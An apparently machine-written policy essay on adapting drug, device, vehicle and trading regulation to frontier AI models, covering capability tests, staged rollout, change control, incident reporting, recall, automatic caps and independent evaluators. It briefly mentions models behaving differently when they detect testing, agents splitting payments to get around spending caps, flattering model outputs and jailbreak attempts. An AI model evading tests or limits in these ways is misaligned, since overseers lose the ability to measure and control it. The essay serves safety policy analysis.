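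In September, senators considered a bill that would have let the federal government block unsafe AI models. Developers could have challenged a decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The Senate talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In November, three House members published an outline for a separate bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*).

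Full FDA-style approval does not transfer, because nobody yet knows what evidence would prove a general-purpose model safe for all its uses. A narrower system could work, in which an agency can block a few developers' models only over listed catastrophic risks. The law should let the agency use classified evidence, as long as a judge can examine it.

### Can a capability test replace a measured rate of harm?

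Catastrophes are too rare for developers to estimate how often they will happen, so developers measure models' dangerous abilities instead. Similarly, regulators often approve cancer drugs because they shrink tumours, without waiting to find out whether patients live longer. Carpenter and Ezell note that most or all new drugs in some fields reach the market on the basis of such indirect measures, though experts still debate the merits of this practice.

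Researchers can check whether tumour shrinkage predicts survival by following patients, but they have no comparable way to check whether a score on a hacking test predicts catastrophic attacks. The harm depends on how many people try, how often they get past the safeguards, and how often the model's help is enough for them to succeed. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to use a model for a major attack, 1% get past the safeguards, and 1% of those succeed. The expected number of attacks is then one every ten years. If each of these figures could be ten times too high or too low, the expected number could be anywhere from one attack in 10,000 years to 100 a year.

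A capability test is more useful for ruling danger out. If skilled testers cannot get a model to help with any part of an attack, the number of people who try matters much less. But the testers have to work as hard as a real attacker would, and someone may later find a better way to draw out the model's abilities. A model may also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested.

The absence of catastrophes so far is weak evidence that general-purpose models are safe. Suppose they have caused none in the four years since ChatGPT's launch. The true rate may be far lower, but by the rule of three it could still be as high as 0.75 a year, which means a 53% chance of at least one catastrophe in any given year. Showing that the rate is below 1% a year would take 300 years without a catastrophe.

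Counting conversations instead of years doesn't solve the problem. After *n* conversations without a catastrophe, the upper limit is 3/*n* per conversation, so the expected number of catastrophes over the next *n* conversations could be as high as three, however large *n* is. Also, most of the record comes from models less capable than today's.

Capability thresholds are therefore a reasonable way to decide which models need stronger safeguards, but passing the tests does not show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Someone still has to weigh the evidence and decide whether it is, as Waymo's Safety Board does when no single score is enough.

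### What early users cannot reveal

A staged rollout is most informative when early users resemble later ones. Nolla's first 100 acne patients were probably much like the next 400. Frontier developers often choose first users they trust, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Those users can find ordinary faults and repair their own software before attackers get similar tools. But they are unlikely to misuse the model, so a first stage without incidents is almost no evidence about misuse after a wider release.

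Developers could follow the vetted stage with a release to a random share of the public. This would have been a good way to catch GPT-4o's flattery, which users noticed within days. It would be worse at catching rare attackers. If one user in a million is a capable attacker, a stage with 100,000 users has about a 10% chance of including one. A stage with 10 million users would include about ten, but they could already use the model to do serious harm.

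Early access also gives the companies that get it a head start over smaller firms. Starting with companies whose software runs on billions of devices is reasonable because their fixes protect everyone who uses that software. An open application process and a published end date would make the head start fairer.

Staged rollout transfers well as a way to find common faults and give defenders time to prepare. It needs separate testing by people trying to break the safeguards, and the developer should publish the condition for starting each new stage.

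### Agreeing on updates in advance

The FDA's change control plans work because a device has a fixed intended use and its maker can list the changes it expects to make. A frontier developer cannot predict everything a new training run will do, but a plan could cover many smaller updates, such as a faster version of the same model, a change of tone or a stricter classifier. A new main training run, weaker safeguards or new ways for the model to act without supervision should require a new evaluation.

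The developer would agree on the tests beforehand. For example, an update might be tested on a set of jailbreaks the developer had not seen and have to block at least as many as the previous version. It might also have to show no large gain on tests of hacking or biology. Anthropic similarly proposes that a developer publish a new public report when a model is "materially more capable" in a risk area, or has materially weaker safeguards, than a comparable earlier model. OpenAI wants clear thresholds for re-evaluating later versions, but neither company gives a number.

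Small updates can add up, as ESMA warns about trading algorithms. Suppose a plan allows gains of up to five points on a hacking test, and each update adds four. If the developer compares each version with the one before, ten updates can add 40 points without breaking the limit. If it compares each version with the last version that outsiders fully evaluated, the second update breaks the limit because the total gain is eight points.

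A plan also cannot include a test for a fault that nobody has thought of, which is how the flattering version of GPT-4o was released. The developer would therefore need to keep the previous version ready and agree in advance on what would trigger a return to it. With those two conditions, change control is one of the easier methods to transfer to models that run on the developer's own servers, but it cannot control what people do to a model they have downloaded.

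### Incident reports and what developers can see

NHTSA's crash reports leave out near misses and the distance driven, two gaps that AI regulators could avoid. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the FRONTIER Act, reports that the bill would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and that three of the four kinds of incident it covers do not require harm. Anthropic proposes a 15-day deadline, and its definition also includes some events that happen before anyone is hurt, such as the theft of a model's weights.

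Regulators would still need a measure of use, because incident counts alone, like crash counts, cannot show which system is safer. They could ask developers how many hours their agents work. But hours would be a poor measure for ordinary chat, and an hour controlling a bank account is riskier than an hour summarising documents. Developers would therefore have to report several kinds of use separately.

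Clearly defining a reportable incident will be difficult. Khan points out that in 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and four years later the US still had not settled which incidents companies must report. A definition that is too broad will bring regulators thousands of trivial reports, while one that is too narrow will let companies leave out the early warnings that matter most.

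Privacy also limits what developers can monitor, because customers give models their medical questions and business secrets and have good reason to object if staff read them. Automated classifiers can count suspicious conversations without anyone reading most of them, but someone has to read a sample to find out how often the classifiers are wrong. Developers also rarely see what users do next. They may notice an agent breaking into a computer, but not a person copying down dangerous instructions. They see nothing when people run a downloaded model on their own machines.

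Voluntary promises to collect evidence later are not enough. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to carry out further studies. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, which would give developers a stronger reason to comply. Incident reporting, together with usage figures, is worth adopting now for hosted models, though it will detect model failures much better than misuse.

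### Recall works only while the developer holds the model

A developer can withdraw a hosted model faster than a carmaker can repair a car. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in less than five hours in June. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* treats this as a recall. The government had no published standard for ordering such a recall, comparable to the FDA's for medical devices.

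Congress has several candidates for such a standard. The FRONTIER Act would require an imminent catastrophic risk. Another House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic suggests that an emergency order could take effect immediately but lapse if a court did not uphold it within a set time. That would allow a fast response while limiting how long a mistaken order could last.

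Even a short withdrawal can do harm. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes a warning that a blunt restriction can "hurt defenders, slow patching, fracture teams". A company that has built its customer service or security checks around one model may have no replacement ready. Trading firms in Europe must plan for what happens after they switch off an algorithm, and businesses that depend on a frontier model should likewise plan for losing access to it. Regulators could also order the smallest withdrawal that removes the danger, such as disabling one ability or switching users to an older model.

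None of this works for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The developer can delete the original files and ask users to delete their copies, but it can't make them. If 100,000 people had downloaded a model and 99.9% deleted it, 100 people would still have copies, and any of them could make more. People who wanted to misuse the model would be among those with the most reason to keep it.

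Recall transfers very well to hosted models but not at all to downloaded ones, so publishing weights needs stronger evidence than hosting. Open weights let researchers study the model closely and let users keep their data on their own machines, and no company or government can suddenly cut off their access. For models well below the capability thresholds, these advantages can easily outweigh the lack of a recall. For a model near a threshold, the developer should first offer a hosted version and have outsiders test the model with its safeguards removed, because anyone who downloads the weights may be able to remove those safeguards.

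### Which quantities could a developer cap?

Automatic limits could have saved Knight Capital most of its losses because a computer can measure the size of an order before sending it. Software can also measure some of a frontier model's actions in time to stop them. A developer or customer could cap how much money an agent spends, how many files it deletes, how many copies of itself it starts, or how long it works before a person has to approve the next step. These limits would work whether the problem came from a bug, a misunderstood instruction or a model acting against its developer's wishes.

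The content of an answer is harder to cap, because a single reply could contain the missing step in a weapon design. Developers can instead restrict repeated attempts. If each jailbreak attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, locking the account after three attempts would limit an attacker's chance of success to 3%. But an attacker with 50 accounts would get 150 attempts and a 78% chance of success, so the lock works only if the developer can tell that the accounts belong to the same attacker.

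Ordinary users would also reach such a limit. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless sessions and a typical user has 20 sessions a month. If the flags are independent, about 7.5% of users would have three or more in a month and lose their accounts. Biologists and security researchers would lose theirs much more often. A short pause or a check by staff would be a better response to a few flags than a permanent ban.

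A capable agent might also get around a limit, for example by splitting a large payment into small ones. As ESMA advises for trading, the limit should cover the total, and the agent should not be able to change it. Automatic limits transfer well to agents that act in the world, but they offer little protection against dangerous information. Developers can adopt these limits without waiting for a law.

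### Who could validate a frontier model?

Like bank validators, evaluators of frontier models need skill, independence and standing. Most people with the skill work for the developers or used to. Khan considers a revolving door between CAISI and developers almost unavoidable, so she recommends cooling-off periods and conflict-of-interest rules.

Evaluators' access is easier to arrange by law. Anthropic would give evaluators its most capable models, unredacted risk reports and reasonable answers to their questions. Evaluators would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish their criticisms. They should also get versions without the safeguards, because they cannot tell how much a model's safety depends on the classifiers by testing only the protected version.

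If developers can choose and pay their evaluators, they may look for a lenient one. Suppose four evaluators each have an independent 20% chance of passing an unsafe model. A developer that could try all four and publish only the best result would have a 59% chance of a pass. If an agency assigned one evaluator at random, the chance would stay at 20%. Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from a common fund and, in high-stakes cases, assigning them at random.

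Khan asks why the US needs private evaluators when it has only about five frontier developers. Government staff could test the developers' models directly and use classified information. An earlier House draft implied funding of about $100 million a year for CAISI, but the agency would still struggle to match the companies' salaries. For comparison, Carpenter and Ezell say the US had more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

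Government evaluators have conflicts of interest too, because the government also buys AI models and may want a supplier to succeed or to comply with its demands. Using both government testers and at least one private evaluator would make it harder for either to hide a bad result. In a September letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups asked for mandatory independent audits and for safety standards set by the government rather than by companies. The Senate talks also involved a dispute over who runs the tests, according to Stan.

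Independent validation is the method most worth transferring, because approval, capability thresholds and change control all depend on someone trustworthy having tested the model. Its weakest point is that a bad result may not stop a release. OpenAI's plan would let a developer publish a bad result and release the model anyway, while under Anthropic's option an agency could block the release because of that result. Anthropic would make outside evaluation compulsory within six months of a law passing. That is probably too soon for a large private profession to develop, but it may be enough time for a government team and a few private evaluators to start evaluating models from the few developers that matter most.
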